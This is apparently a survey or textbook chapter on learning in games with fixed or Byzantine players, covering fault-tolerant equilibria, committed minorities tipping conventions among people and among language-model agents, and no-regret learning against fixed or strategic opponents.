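A fault-tolerant equilibrium protects agents who are already playing it, but doesn't guarantee that learners will find it. Suppose that staying at home in the original pandemic game has a payoff of 0.4. In the symmetric equilibrium everyone goes out with probability 0.6, and with 1,000 others it tolerates 41 deviators if players are willing to forgo a gain of up to 0.01 from changing strategy. Stage learners start at random, so about half of them go out and the payoff from going out is 0.5. They all go out in the next stage and all stay at home in the one after. Like the drivers who all move to the faster road, they keep alternating even without deviators.

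Vasal and Berry (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, find that deviators can have far more influence away from an equilibrium than close to it. In one example, each player chooses one of three actions and receives 1 if no other action is more common among the other players. With 100 players, everyone choosing the same action is an equilibrium that tolerates 49 deviators. But if the other learners are evenly split between two actions, a single deviator can determine which is a player's better reply. Vasal and Berry conclude that whether a tolerant equilibrium exists often depends on what happens near it rather than on the game as a whole.

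A single adversary could even keep a group from ever reaching this equilibrium. Suppose that 50 learners are on the first action and 49 on the second, and that the adversary joins the 49. Every learner now sees 49 others on their own action and 50 on the other, so they all switch. That leaves 49 learners on the first action and 50 on the second, and the adversary moves to the first. The learners all switch again, and keep switching until one of them makes a mistake that breaks the tie. Lemma 5.3 does not rule this out, because the payoffs jump when one action overtakes another and no Lipschitz constant can bound them.

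## Games in which a few non-learners change the outcome

The convergence theorem for stage learners covers games that are large, anonymous and continuous, and in which repeated best replies converge. To show that each of the first three conditions matters, Kash and colleagues constructed three games that each lack one of them. Agents who always chose best replies would reach an equilibrium in all three games, but stage learners reach one far more slowly or not at all. None of the games includes fixed players, but they show the kinds of games in which a single fixed player could do great damage.

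### Small, unequal and discontinuous games

The first is the ladder game, in which three agents climb together, one rung at a time, towards an equilibrium at the top rung, *k*. One mistake can send them all back to the bottom. Suppose all three are on rung 3, and one moves to 5 by mistake while the others correctly move to 4. An agent whose two partners are on different rungs usually does best at 0, so both agents on rung 4 drop to 0. The agent on 5 then drops to 1, the others join it a stage later, and all three have to climb again.

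If the agents make no mistakes, they typically need *k* + 2 stages. They spend one stage on their random starting rungs and one on rung 0, and then climb *k* rungs. The simulated learners explored 5 percent of the time, and each stage was long enough for a learner to try each of the other rungs about five times. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Top rung *k* | Stages without mistakes (*k* + 2) | Stages the learners needed |
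|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 11 | 19.3 |
| 14 | 16 | 25.8 |
| 19 | 21 | 39.5 |
| 24 | 26 | 37.3 |
| 29 | 31 | 102.7 |
| 34 | 36 | 169.4 |
| 39 | 41 | 246.6 |

Kash and colleagues conjecture that the learning time grows exponentially with the number of rungs. A simple calculation supports this. If there is a 5 percent chance in each stage that one of the three agents errs, the group needs an average of about 128 stages to complete 39 in a row without a mistake, and about 1,070 to complete 78. Climbing a ladder twice as high therefore takes more than eight times as long.

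Adding agents does not help if their choices do not affect payoffs. In the non-anonymous version, a large population is divided into three groups, and one agent from each group plays the ladder game. Everyone else receives the same payoff as their group's player, so the population learns as slowly as three agents would. A single fixed player among those three could keep everyone from settling at the top of the ladder, even if fixed players made up only a millionth of the population.

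The discontinuous game has many agents, all equally important, and two actions. Action 0 always yields a payoff of 1. Action 1 yields 10 if all the other agents choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. If half the agents start on each action, everyone's best reply is action 0. Once they all play action 0, the best reply is action 1, so they all switch to it and stay.

Exploration can prevent stage learners from making that last move. When they are all on action 0, action 1 is beneficial only in rounds when nobody else is exploring. With an exploration rate of 5 percent, this happens in 63 percent of rounds with ten agents, 0.6 percent with 100, and practically never with 1,000. In the simulations, ten agents settled on action 1 after about ten stages. With 100 agents, most stayed on action 0, while a small fraction who had tried action 1 at a lucky moment switched to it every other stage.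 With 1,000 agents, essentially everyone stayed on action 0, whereas adding agents had made learning easier in the contribution game.

A single fixed player who always chose action 1 would have the same effect even if nobody explored. No learner would ever see all the other players on action 0, so the learners would stay on action 0 and earn 1 each. The fixed player would earn 10 every round from action 1, which everyone chooses at the equilibrium.

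### Errors that build up

Errors do not accumulate in the convergence proof, but in a consensus game one agent's error can give its neighbours a good reason to switch. The agents form a network, and each chooses red or blue. An agent's cost is the number of its neighbours with the other colour, and the total cost is the number of links between agents who disagree, plus one. An agent who judges costs correctly switches only if this reduces its own disagreements, which also reduces the total, so the total cost never rises without errors or deviators.

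Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009), in *The Price of Uncertainty*, asked how much total cost can rise if agents slightly misjudge their own costs. Each agent may overestimate or underestimate a cost by a factor of up to 1 + *u*, and an adversary chooses the errors and the order in which agents move. The price of uncertainty is the largest possible ratio of a later total cost to the initial one. Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich (2011), in *The Snowball Effect of Uncertainty in Potential Games*, defined the price of Byzantine behaviour as the same ratio when everyone judges costs correctly but *B* Byzantine agents join the game.

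One Byzantine agent can greatly raise the total cost even in a very simple network. Balcan and colleagues consider a line of agents who all start on red, with the Byzantine agent at one end. When it switches to blue, the second agent has one neighbour of each colour and is indifferent, so it may switch too. The Byzantine agent then returns to red. The third agent now has one blue neighbour and one red, so it may also switch to blue, after which the second can go back to red. By repeating this process, the Byzantine agent can make the colours alternate along the whole line. The total cost rises from 1 to *n*, the number of agents, although no other agent ever makes a move that raises its own cost.

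In denser networks the cost can rise much further. Bai and Sun (2026), in *The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus*, determined how much damage misjudgements can do, except when *u* is very small relative to the number of agents. The table ignores constant factors, so the figures in its last column are only orders of magnitude.

| Disturbance | Result | Largest rise in total cost | With *n* = 10,000 and *u* = 0.1 |
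|---|---|---|---|
| One Byzantine agent | Balcan and colleagues | At least *n* | 10,000 |
| *B* Byzantine agents | Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich | *n*√(*nB*) | 1,000,000 if *B* = 1 |
| Misjudgements up to *u* | Balcan and colleagues | At least *nu* | 1,000 |
| Misjudgements up to *u* | Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich | Between *n*²*u*³ and *n*²*u* | 100,000 to 10,000,000 |
| Misjudgements up to *u* | Bai and Sun | *n*²*u*² | 1,000,000 |

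The first Byzantine agent does the most harm, since four together do only twice the damage of one. Ehrlich (2016), in *Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization*, proves this by studying networks in which the Byzantine agents can turn everyone else from one colour to the other. In such a network, at least half of an agent's neighbours must have switched before it does. The number of links between agents who have switched and agents who have not therefore never exceeds the Byzantine agents' initial number of such links, which is at most *B* times *n*. This limits how many links the network can have, and so how many links can end up in disagreement.

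The effects of small misjudgements compound in a layered network, where every agent is linked to everyone in the layers before and after its own. Suppose that *u* is 0.1, that three successive layers have 100, 110 and 121 agents, and that the layer of 100 has turned red while the later ones are still blue. Each agent in the middle layer has 100 red neighbours and 121 blue ones, so it should stay blue. But if it overestimates its red neighbours by a factor of 1.1 and underestimates its blue ones by the same factor, it counts 110 of each and may switch. Once the whole middle layer has switched, the number of links between agents who disagree has risen from 11,000 to 13,310. The next layer can then make the same error, and red spreads through ever larger layers.

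If the first layer then turns blue again, a second wave follows, and later waves eventually leave most of the network in stripes, with on the order of *n*²*u* disagreements. An agent with few neighbours cannot start a wave, because a small misjudgement changes nothing unless the two counts are nearly equal. With *u* = 0.01, an agent who wrongly switches must already disagree with at least 50 neighbours. The price of uncertainty therefore depends on how many disagreements are needed at the start. The 2011 construction needed about 1/*u*², while Bai and Sun found one that needs only about 1/*u* and proved that no network can do worse. An agent with many links can switch only if it already disagrees with many of its neighbours, so the agents who switch early limit how many links later ones can have.

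These results describe the worst possible network. Balcan and colleagues found that the robustness of scheduling jobs on several machines depends on whether the machines are identical. If each job runs fast on one machine and slowly on the other, a single Byzantine job can cause the other jobs to move one by one to machines where they run slowly, raising the load on the busiest machine from 2 to about *n*. If all machines are identical, that load never exceeds twice the optimum plus the Byzantine jobs' own running time, because moving a job cannot make it take longer to run.

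The convergence theorem assumes that every sequence of approximate best replies converges, and the consensus game violates this assumption. In the layered network, agents who accept a slightly worse colour can keep switching for as long as the adversary likes. Agents also occupy different positions in the network, so the harm they can do depends on which of them err as well as how many.

### How rare mistakes must be

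In the layered network, many agents misjudge slightly. Rare outright mistakes can also undo convergence. Ferraioli and Penna constructed a line of players in which this happens when the players update in a bad order. Each player prefers action 1 if everyone ahead has chosen it, and action 0 otherwise, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1.

With four players, the damaging order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, repeated. Between any two turns of a player other than the last, someone further back moves. If player 1 chooses 0 by mistake, the next player to move sees this and correctly chooses 0 too. Player 1 soon returns to choosing 1, but before the player who copied the 0 can do the same, someone further back has reacted to that player's 0. The mistake almost always reaches the last player this way, and that player keeps choosing 0 until their next turn, a full cycle later.

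With 20 players, this order takes 524,288 updates to repeat. Even if players err only once in about 58,000 updates, the proof shows that the chance that they are at the equilibrium at any given moment is at most about 10 percent. If the players take turns in simple rotation instead, the paper's other main result is that this chance is at least 90 percent after 400 updates, provided they err no more than once in 4,000. Simple rotation therefore tolerates mistakes about 15 times as frequent as those that prevent convergence under the longer order.

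In general, Ferraioli and Penna prove that play still converges if the probability of a mistake is below a constant divided by *gRℓ* log *ℓ*. Here *g* is the largest number of players who update at once, *R* is the number of steps within which everyone is likely to have had a turn, and *ℓ* is the number of steps needed to rule out every action except those of the equilibrium. The damaging order has an enormous *R* because the last player so rarely gets a turn. Ferraioli and Penna also show that their example can arise in the protocol internet providers use to route traffic to each other, even under a realistic model of the providers' commercial relationships. Kash and colleagues had listed this kind of routing among the games that suit stage learners, but providers in a chain of routes are not anonymous.

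Mistakes can even give a player a reason to stop learning. The game below is a version of an example by Ferraioli and Penna, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 32, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 30 |

The row player always does better with Top, so the equilibrium is (Top, Left). Suppose both players are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes err, and err more often when a mistake lowers their payoff less. If the column player always chooses Right, a mistake lowers the row player's payoff by only 1, and with a moderate amount of noise the row player makes it 4.7 percent of the time. The column player earns 30 in each of those rounds, or about 1.42 per round on average, compared with about 1.02 if it learns like the row player. Some agents may therefore deliberately play a fixed strategy, which a designer who expects only accidental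 errors would not anticipate.

### Why conventions have tipping points

Congestion tends to dampen the effect of fixed players, but conventions amplify it because each person who adopts a word, a standard or a side of the road makes that choice more useful to everyone else.

A game with two actions shows what follows. Agents meet in random pairs. Both receive *a* if they both choose A, both receive *b* if they both choose B, and they receive nothing if their choices differ. If a share *x* of the population chooses B, then A earns *a*(1 − *x*) on average and B earns *bx*. B is therefore the better reply when

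*x* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose everyone has settled on A, and then a committed minority, a group of fixed players who always play B, joins the population. As long as the minority's share is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), learners who measure payoffs accurately all stay with A. The minority then counts as a bounded error, because its only effect is that learners lose a little whenever they meet one of its members. Above that share, the learners all switch to B, and each switch gives the others more reason to follow. The threshold is one half if the two conventions are equally good, and one third if B pays twice as much as A.

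People rarely measure average payoffs that accurately. Learners might instead remember their last 12 partners and use whichever of two equally good names was more common among them, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If 20 percent of the population is committed to B, about 1 percent of the learners switch to B at first because they happen to have met an unusual number of committed agents. Others then meet B slightly more often, but its use levels off at about 1.6 percent of the learners.

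If 25 percent of the population is committed to B, 3.4 percent of the learners switch at first, and B's overall share rises to nearly 28 percent. This misleads more learners, whose choices mislead still more, until nearly everyone uses B. In this calculation the tipping point is about 24 percent, less than half the tipping point for accurate learners. Chance errors and fixed players add up here, as in the error budget, but each error also makes further errors more likely.

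### Committed minorities in theory and in the laboratory

The tipping point is even lower in an influential model. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie and colleagues (2011) study the naming game, in which each agent holds the name A, the name B, or both. In each step, one agent says a name it holds to another. If the listener does not have that name, it adds it. If the listener already has it, both agents drop the other name. Committed agents never drop their own name.

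A small committed minority leaves the population in a stable state where most agents still use the old name. To reach the new consensus, the others would have to cross an unstable balance point. With hardly any committed agents, this point is far from the stable state, at about 38 percent of agents holding only the old name, 38 percent holding only the new one, and the rest holding both. As the minority grows, the stable state and the balance point move closer together until both disappear, and nothing then stops the new name from spreading. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, puts the threshold at around 10 percent. Agents in this model have such short memories that hearing the new name twice in a row converts them completely.

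Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the size of the group. Every group soon agreed on a name.

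The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Each of five trials compared a group with less than 25 percent confederates to one with at least 25 percent. With the smaller minorities, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. With the larger ones, most participants adopted it in all five groups. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 percent. In one trial, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

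Centola and colleagues had predicted this result with a model much like the calculation with 12 remembered partners. With a memory of 9 to 13 interactions, the model correctly predicted 80 percent of the participants' choices. Its tipping point for large populations is 24.3 percent. The tipping point would be lower if people remembered fewer than five interactions, but it remains well below half even if they remember more than a hundred. The results did not fit the prediction of a 10 percent tipping point.

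Centola and colleagues studied ten small groups, too few to establish a universal threshold, and they do not claim to have found one. People may also be more attached to their everyday conventions than participants were to a name for a stranger's face. When the researchers added this attachment to their model, the required minority grew only slightly. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in controlled experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. An analyst might therefore be able to estimate how many fixed players a particular population can tolerate before any of them appear.

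### Committed minorities among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game with one another. The models developed shared conventions without central control, and the populations showed biases absent from the individual models. A committed minority could overturn an established convention here too, but *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of committed agents required varied from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model. Conventions therefore ranged from barely stable to far more stable than any in the experiments with people.

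Bias towards particular words is a plausible reason for such extreme values. A model inclined towards one word behaves as if matching on that word gave a higher reward, so a few agents promoting it can be enough to tip the population, while tipping it towards the other word takes many more. Assuming that all populations tip at 25 percent would therefore overestimate the safety of some and underestimate that of others.

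Passaro and colleagues extended this work to much larger populations in which agents interact only with their neighbours in a network. They simulated up to 100,000 agents by using tables of model behaviour rather than querying the models at every step. The tables recorded how four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) choose between two words, given what happened in their last five interactions. To measure tipping points, they started 10,000 agents on one word, fixed some of them on the other, and found the smallest fixed share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

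In the most unequal network, half of the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5 percent, the hubs, had between 36 and 100. The table gives the median share of fixed agents needed to overturn a convention. The last column gives those agents' share of all participation in conversations, a rough calculation from the reported numbers of neighbours.

| Where the fixed agents are | Share of agents needed | Their approximate share of participation |
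|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | 18% |
| At random | 16% | 16% |
| At agents with few neighbours | 35% | 17% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten when measured in agents, but hardly at all when measured in participation. A hub takes part in about 12 times as many conversations as an agent with few neighbours, so fixing its strategy has a larger effect on what others experience. This suggests that, at least in this network, the error-counting argument could be repaired for agents of unequal importance by weighting each deviator by how often others meet it. The weighting would not repair the argument for the ladder game, where a few agents determine everyone's payoffs, because their weighted share would be large from the start.

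For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in populations where any two agents could meet. Tests that mix all agents together may therefore overstate a system's robustness. The policies come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the thresholds may well differ for newer ones. But attacks on hubs needed the fewest non-learners under every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested.

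Earlier models of human populations gave similar results. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models agents with different propensities to communicate. A minority of very active committed agents could overturn a consensus at about a tenth of the size needed when the committed agents were chosen at random. Dividing the population into separate communities made this harder, because committed agents had less contact with people outside their own community.

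### Fixed agents next to noisy learners

Log-linear learning normally leads agents in a network to the better of two conventions. One agent at a time reconsiders its action and is more likely to choose better actions, but sometimes chooses worse ones. Suppose two neighbours each receive 1.25 if both choose *x*, 1 if both choose *y*, and nothing if they differ. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019) states that in such games log-linear learners all choose *x* almost all the time, whatever the shape of the network, provided an agent rarely chooses a worse action when it reconsiders.

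This may no longer hold if an adversary influences some of the agents. In *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (2019), the adversary adds fixed agents to the network, each linked to one learner. A learner linked to a fixed agent that always plays *y* earns an extra 1 whenever it also plays *y*. The learners favour the outcome with the largest potential, which here is the sum of the payoffs over all links, including those to fixed agents, counting each link once.

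In a ring of 1,000 learners, four fixed agents can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose the adversary attaches one fixed agent to each of four adjacent learners. If those learners move from *x* to *y*, the three links between them lose 0.25 each and the two links to the rest of the ring lose 1.25 each, a total of 3.25. The links to the fixed agents gain 4, so the potential rises by 0.75 and the four learners stay on *y* nearly all the time. Three fixed agents attached to adjacent learners would only give the two outcomes equal potential, and four scattered around the ring would change nothing.

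The effect stays local in this ring because each additional learner on *y* without a fixed neighbour would lower the potential by 0.25. If all 1,000 learners were linked to each other, even fixed agents attached to every one of them would not be enough, since the links between learners would far outweigh the links to fixed agents. Fixed agents are therefore most effective where learners have few other neighbours. A designer may not know which learners an adversary wants to influence. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (2020) studies how much performance a network loses if the designer prepares for the wrong type of adversary.

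### Fixed players who improve the outcome

If a few fixed players can lead a population away from a good outcome, they may also be able to lead it towards one. Suppose everyone uses convention A, although matching on B yields twice the payoff. No learner has a reason to switch alone, but once slightly more than a third of the population always plays B, every accurate learner switches. The fixed players can then start learning too, because B is now their best reply.

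The Byzantine agent at the end of the line can also restore consensus when the colours alternate along the line. It does this by making the harmful switches in reverse order, which works because the other agents were indifferent each time they switched. Ehrlich proves more generally that, in any network, if a group of Byzantine agents can turn everyone else from one colour to the other, the same group can lead the population from any pattern of colours to any other, including full agreement.

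In the ring, one fixed agent can cancel out the other four. If a designer attaches an agent that always plays *x* to one of the four affected learners, the change in potential from moving all four learners to *y* drops by 1.25, from 0.75 to −0.5, so the learners return to *x*.

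## What a single learner can secure against a fixed opponent

In a two-player game, one fixed player is half the population, which is more than any error budget can cover. The learner cannot bring about an equilibrium alone, but it may still earn a good payoff.

Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a fixed player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

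| Learner's action | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper in every round, which earns 0.25 on average. The two players are then not at an equilibrium, because the fixed player loses 0.25 a round on average and could win every round by switching to scissors. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose all three actions equally often. That strategy breaks even against any opponent, so a learner who stuck to it would gain nothing from the fixed player's preference for rock.

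### Finding the best reply

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, required a learner to settle on a strategy and to find a best reply to players whose strategies become fixed. The second requirement, which Conitzer and Sandholm later also imposed, is the stationary-opponent standard, and several quite different algorithms meet it.

The oldest is fictitious play, in which the learner plays the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In the example, rock looks better than paper only if scissors has made up more than a third of the fixed player's choices. The chance of this is about 3 percent after 100 rounds and about 1 in 10,000 after 400.

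Bowling and Veloso's own method, Win or Learn Fast, gradually shifts the learner's probabilities towards the action that currently gives the highest reward, in small steps while the learner is winning and larger ones while it is losing. A version in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* counts the learner as winning if its current strategy does better than the average of its past strategies. Against a fixed player, the same action is best in every round, so steps of either size lead to it. The changing step size matters when two learners play each other, because with constant steps they can circle an equilibrium forever. Bowling and Veloso proved that Win or Learn Fast converges in that case, but only when each learner has two actions, can see the other's probabilities and takes infinitely small steps.

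AWESOME, the algorithm by Conitzer and Sandholm, removes those restrictions. It does need to know the payoff table and to observe the other players' actions. It works in epochs, or blocks of rounds:

1. It computes an equilibrium and plays its own part. All copies of AWESOME compute the same equilibrium.
2. After each epoch, it compares how often every player chose each action, itself included, with the equilibrium probabilities. If all the differences are within a tolerance, it carries on.
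3. If not, it picks an action at random and plays it for an epoch.
4. It then switches to another action if that would have earned significantly more against the others' latest frequencies.
5. After each further epoch, it compares every player's frequencies with those of the epoch before. If any have changed by more than a second tolerance, it discards everything it has learned, goes back to playing its part of the equilibrium and continues from step 2. Otherwise it repeats step 4.

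The epochs grow longer and the tolerances shrink. If both stayed constant, a player who randomises would eventually produce unusual frequencies by chance and trigger a restart. Conitzer and Sandholm lengthen the epochs fast enough that, after any restart, there is a positive probability that no such false alarm ever occurs.

In the example, AWESOME starts by playing each action a third of the time. The fixed player chooses rock half of the time, so AWESOME rejects the equilibrium hypothesis once the first tolerance falls below about one sixth. If it then picks paper, it can stay there permanently. If it picks rock, paper would earn 0.25 more, but AWESOME switches only when this gain exceeds the product of the number of players, the number of actions, the second tolerance and the gap between the best and worst payoffs. With two players, three actions and a gap of 2, the second tolerance must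 fall to about 2 percent. AWESOME then treats its own switch to paper as a change of strategy and restarts. Conitzer and Sandholm designed it this way because other copies of AWESOME would detect the switch and restart too, and the copies need to stay synchronised.

A run therefore lasts only if AWESOME picked paper at the start. Since every restart has some chance of being the last, and AWESOME cannot stay on a worse action forever, it reaches the best reply with probability 1. The proof does not show how long this takes.

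### Asking for payoffs instead of convergence

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected in 2004 that these standards concern what the learner plays rather than what it earns, and only in the limit. They proposed three requirements, each of which a learner must nearly meet, with high probability, within a reasonable number of rounds:

- Targeted optimality: against a chosen class of opponents, such as fixed players, it earns as much as a best reply would.
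- Safety: against anyone else, it earns at least what it could guarantee itself in a single round.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns at least as much as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

Safety matters because an opponent may only pretend to be fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner who always plays paper loses every round once such an opponent switches to scissors. Powers and Shoham's algorithm first checks whether the opponent's frequencies stay steady, and plays a best reply if they do. Whenever its average payoff later drops below the safe level, it temporarily switches to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to the cube of the ratio of the payoff range to the permitted shortfall, so halving the shortfall requires eight times as many rounds.

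Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament of 200,000-round games. All the adaptive algorithms did about equally well against the four fixed strategies, and differences between them appeared only against other learners.

### Why no-regret guarantees need no assumption about the opponent

A learner with a no-regret guarantee does not have to decide whether its opponent is fixed. If the learner plays *a*ₜ in round *t* and the opponent plays *b*ₜ, the learner's regret after *T* rounds is

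(1/*T*) × [max over *a* of Σ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)],

where *u* is the learner's payoff. The first sum is what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent's actions.

Fictitious play, which always chooses the action with the best record, does not keep regret low against every opponent. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this rule is optimal when each round is an independent draw from one distribution, as it is against a fixed player. But an opponent who can predict the choice can make it fail every time, and any learner that never randomises has this weakness. With two actions, if the learner's choice always pays 0 and the other action pays 1, the learner earns nothing, although playing one of the two actions throughout would have paid 1 in at least half of the rounds.

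Blum and Mansour describe a randomised algorithm that avoids it. Suppose for simplicity that every action either wins or loses in each round. Each action starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the learner multiplies the weight of every losing action by 1 − η, for some small η. If the losing actions hold a share *F* of the total weight before this update, the learner loses with probability *F*, and the update reduces the total weight by a fraction η*F*.

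The total weight therefore shrinks quickly if the learner loses often. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best single action, which shrinks only when that action loses. So the learner cannot lose much more often than the best action does. The opponent's only role in this argument is to determine which actions lose in each round, and the argument holds for any such choice, even if the opponent knows the weights.

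With *N* actions and a suitable η, the learner's expected losses exceed those of the best action by at most 2√(*T* ln *N*), and a similar algorithm gives the same bound for losses anywhere between 0 and 1. In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs span a range of 2, average regret is therefore at most 0.042 after 10,000 rounds. A learner who sees the opponent's choices will average at least 0.208 against the fixed player, close to the 0.25 from always playing paper.

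Under the same bound, a skilled opponent could take a few hundred points in total from the learner over those 10,000 rounds. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) shows how to avoid most of that risk in symmetric zero-sum games, even if the learner sees only its own payoffs. Its algorithm mixes the equilibrium strategy with a no-regret algorithm. In a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the no-regret part starts with a weight of about 1 in 4,400. Whenever the equilibrium strategy seems to have fallen too far behind the best alternative, the algorithm doubles that weight and restarts the no-regret part. The no-regret part reaches full weight after at most 13 doublings.

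In rock-paper-scissors, this learner's expected total loss never exceeds 2, the difference between winning and losing a single round. Against an exploitable fixed player, its winnings still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The guarantee requires an equilibrium that uses every action, because a learner who sees only its own payoffs learns nothing about an action it never tries. If the equilibrium omits some actions, the learner can restrict itself to the ones it includes, but it can then win only as much as those actions allow.

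### When the opponent reacts

Regret holds the opponent's actions fixed while it changes the learner's. This makes little sense if the opponent would have acted differently. Policy regret, which Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, examine in detail, compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, including the opponent's reactions. As an average per round, it is

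(1/*T*) × [max over *a* of Σ *u*ₜ(*a*, …, *a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)].

The payoff *u*ₜ now depends on all the learner's actions up to round *t*, because the opponent may have responded to them.

The two measures differ in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 4 and the other receives 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous action.

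| Learner's behaviour | Average payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | About 1 | 0 | About 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The constant defector has no regret because cooperating against an opponent who defects would have scored even less. The constant cooperator scores three times as much but has a regret of 1, because defecting each time the opponent cooperated would have scored 4. Arora and colleagues prove that in some situations no sequence of actions keeps both measures low.

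A fixed player's actions do not depend on what the learner does, so each *u*ₜ depends only on the learner's action in that round and the two formulas are identical. An ordinary no-regret guarantee is therefore enough against fixed players.

If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last few actions, the learner can repeat each action for longer than the opponent's memory, much as stage learners do, and then compare blocks of rounds. No method works against every opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent might reward or punish the learner forever for the learner's first move. Arora and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms whose behaviour changes little when a few past actions change, a condition that many common algorithms meet.

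### A fixed strategy as a calculated choice

A player with a fixed mixed strategy may have chosen it because the other player learns. In the payoff table with Up and Down, the column player's best reply is Right when the row player plays Up more than a third of the time.

| Probability of Up | Column player's best reply | Row player's average payoff | Column player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
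| 0 | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Left | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.34 | Right | 3.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | Right | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | Right | 3 | 2 |

The row player does best by playing Up just often enough to make Right the better reply. The game's Stackelberg value is the most the row player can earn by committing to a strategy in advance, if the column player then plays a best reply and breaks ties in the row player's favour. Here it is 11/3 (about 3.67), compared with 2 at the equilibrium.

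The row player chooses Up 34 percent of the time, although Down's payoff is 1 higher whatever the column player does. Its regret is therefore 0.34 a round, but its policy regret is negative, because playing Down every time would have earned it only 2, and playing Up every time only 3. Someone watching its choices would probably still think it careless. Hartline makes the same point about markets, where a seller who deliberately commits to high prices looks exactly like one who posts them out of ignorance.

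*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The player shifts its mixed strategy slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Every other action then lowers the learner's payoff by at least some minimum amount, so a learner with low regret can choose those actions only a limited number of times.

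When the row player plays Up with probability 0.34, each choice of Left adds 0.02 to the column player's regret. If the column player's total regret is at most 200, it can therefore choose Left in at most 10,000 rounds. With a probability of 0.4, each choice of Left adds 0.2, and the limit falls to 1,000 rounds. The row player gives up 0.06 a round by using the higher probability to make the column player learn faster.

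This motive does not explain the fixed player in rock-paper-scissors. In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff, so no commitment can earn more, and that player is losing through habit, error or a preference for rock. Commitment also backfires if both players try it. Powers and Shoham's tournament included two "Bully" strategies, which commit to whatever gives the highest payoff against a learner. They did well against adaptive opponents but finished near the bottom in self-play. In the game of chicken, for example, a player who always dares gets 4 while a learner yields and gets 1, but two players who always dare both get 0.

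### Earning more than commitment allows

Deng and colleagues also found that a player facing a no-regret learner cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run by changing strategy over time if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The column player in the payoff table has two actions, so the row player's long-run limit is 11/3.

With three actions, many standard no-regret algorithms can lose more. These algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. The weighting algorithm Blum and Mansour describe is one of them. The game below adapts the example from Deng and colleagues and lists the row player's payoff first.

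| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player cannot earn more than zero with any fixed mixture. If the row player plays Bottom more than half of the time, the learner chooses Middle and the row player loses 2 a round. If the row player plays Bottom less often, it averages zero or less against Right and always gets zero against Left.

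If the row player instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, the learner's totals for each action change as follows.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds and then switches to Right rather than Middle, because Middle's low early payoffs take the rest of the game to make up. The row player earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

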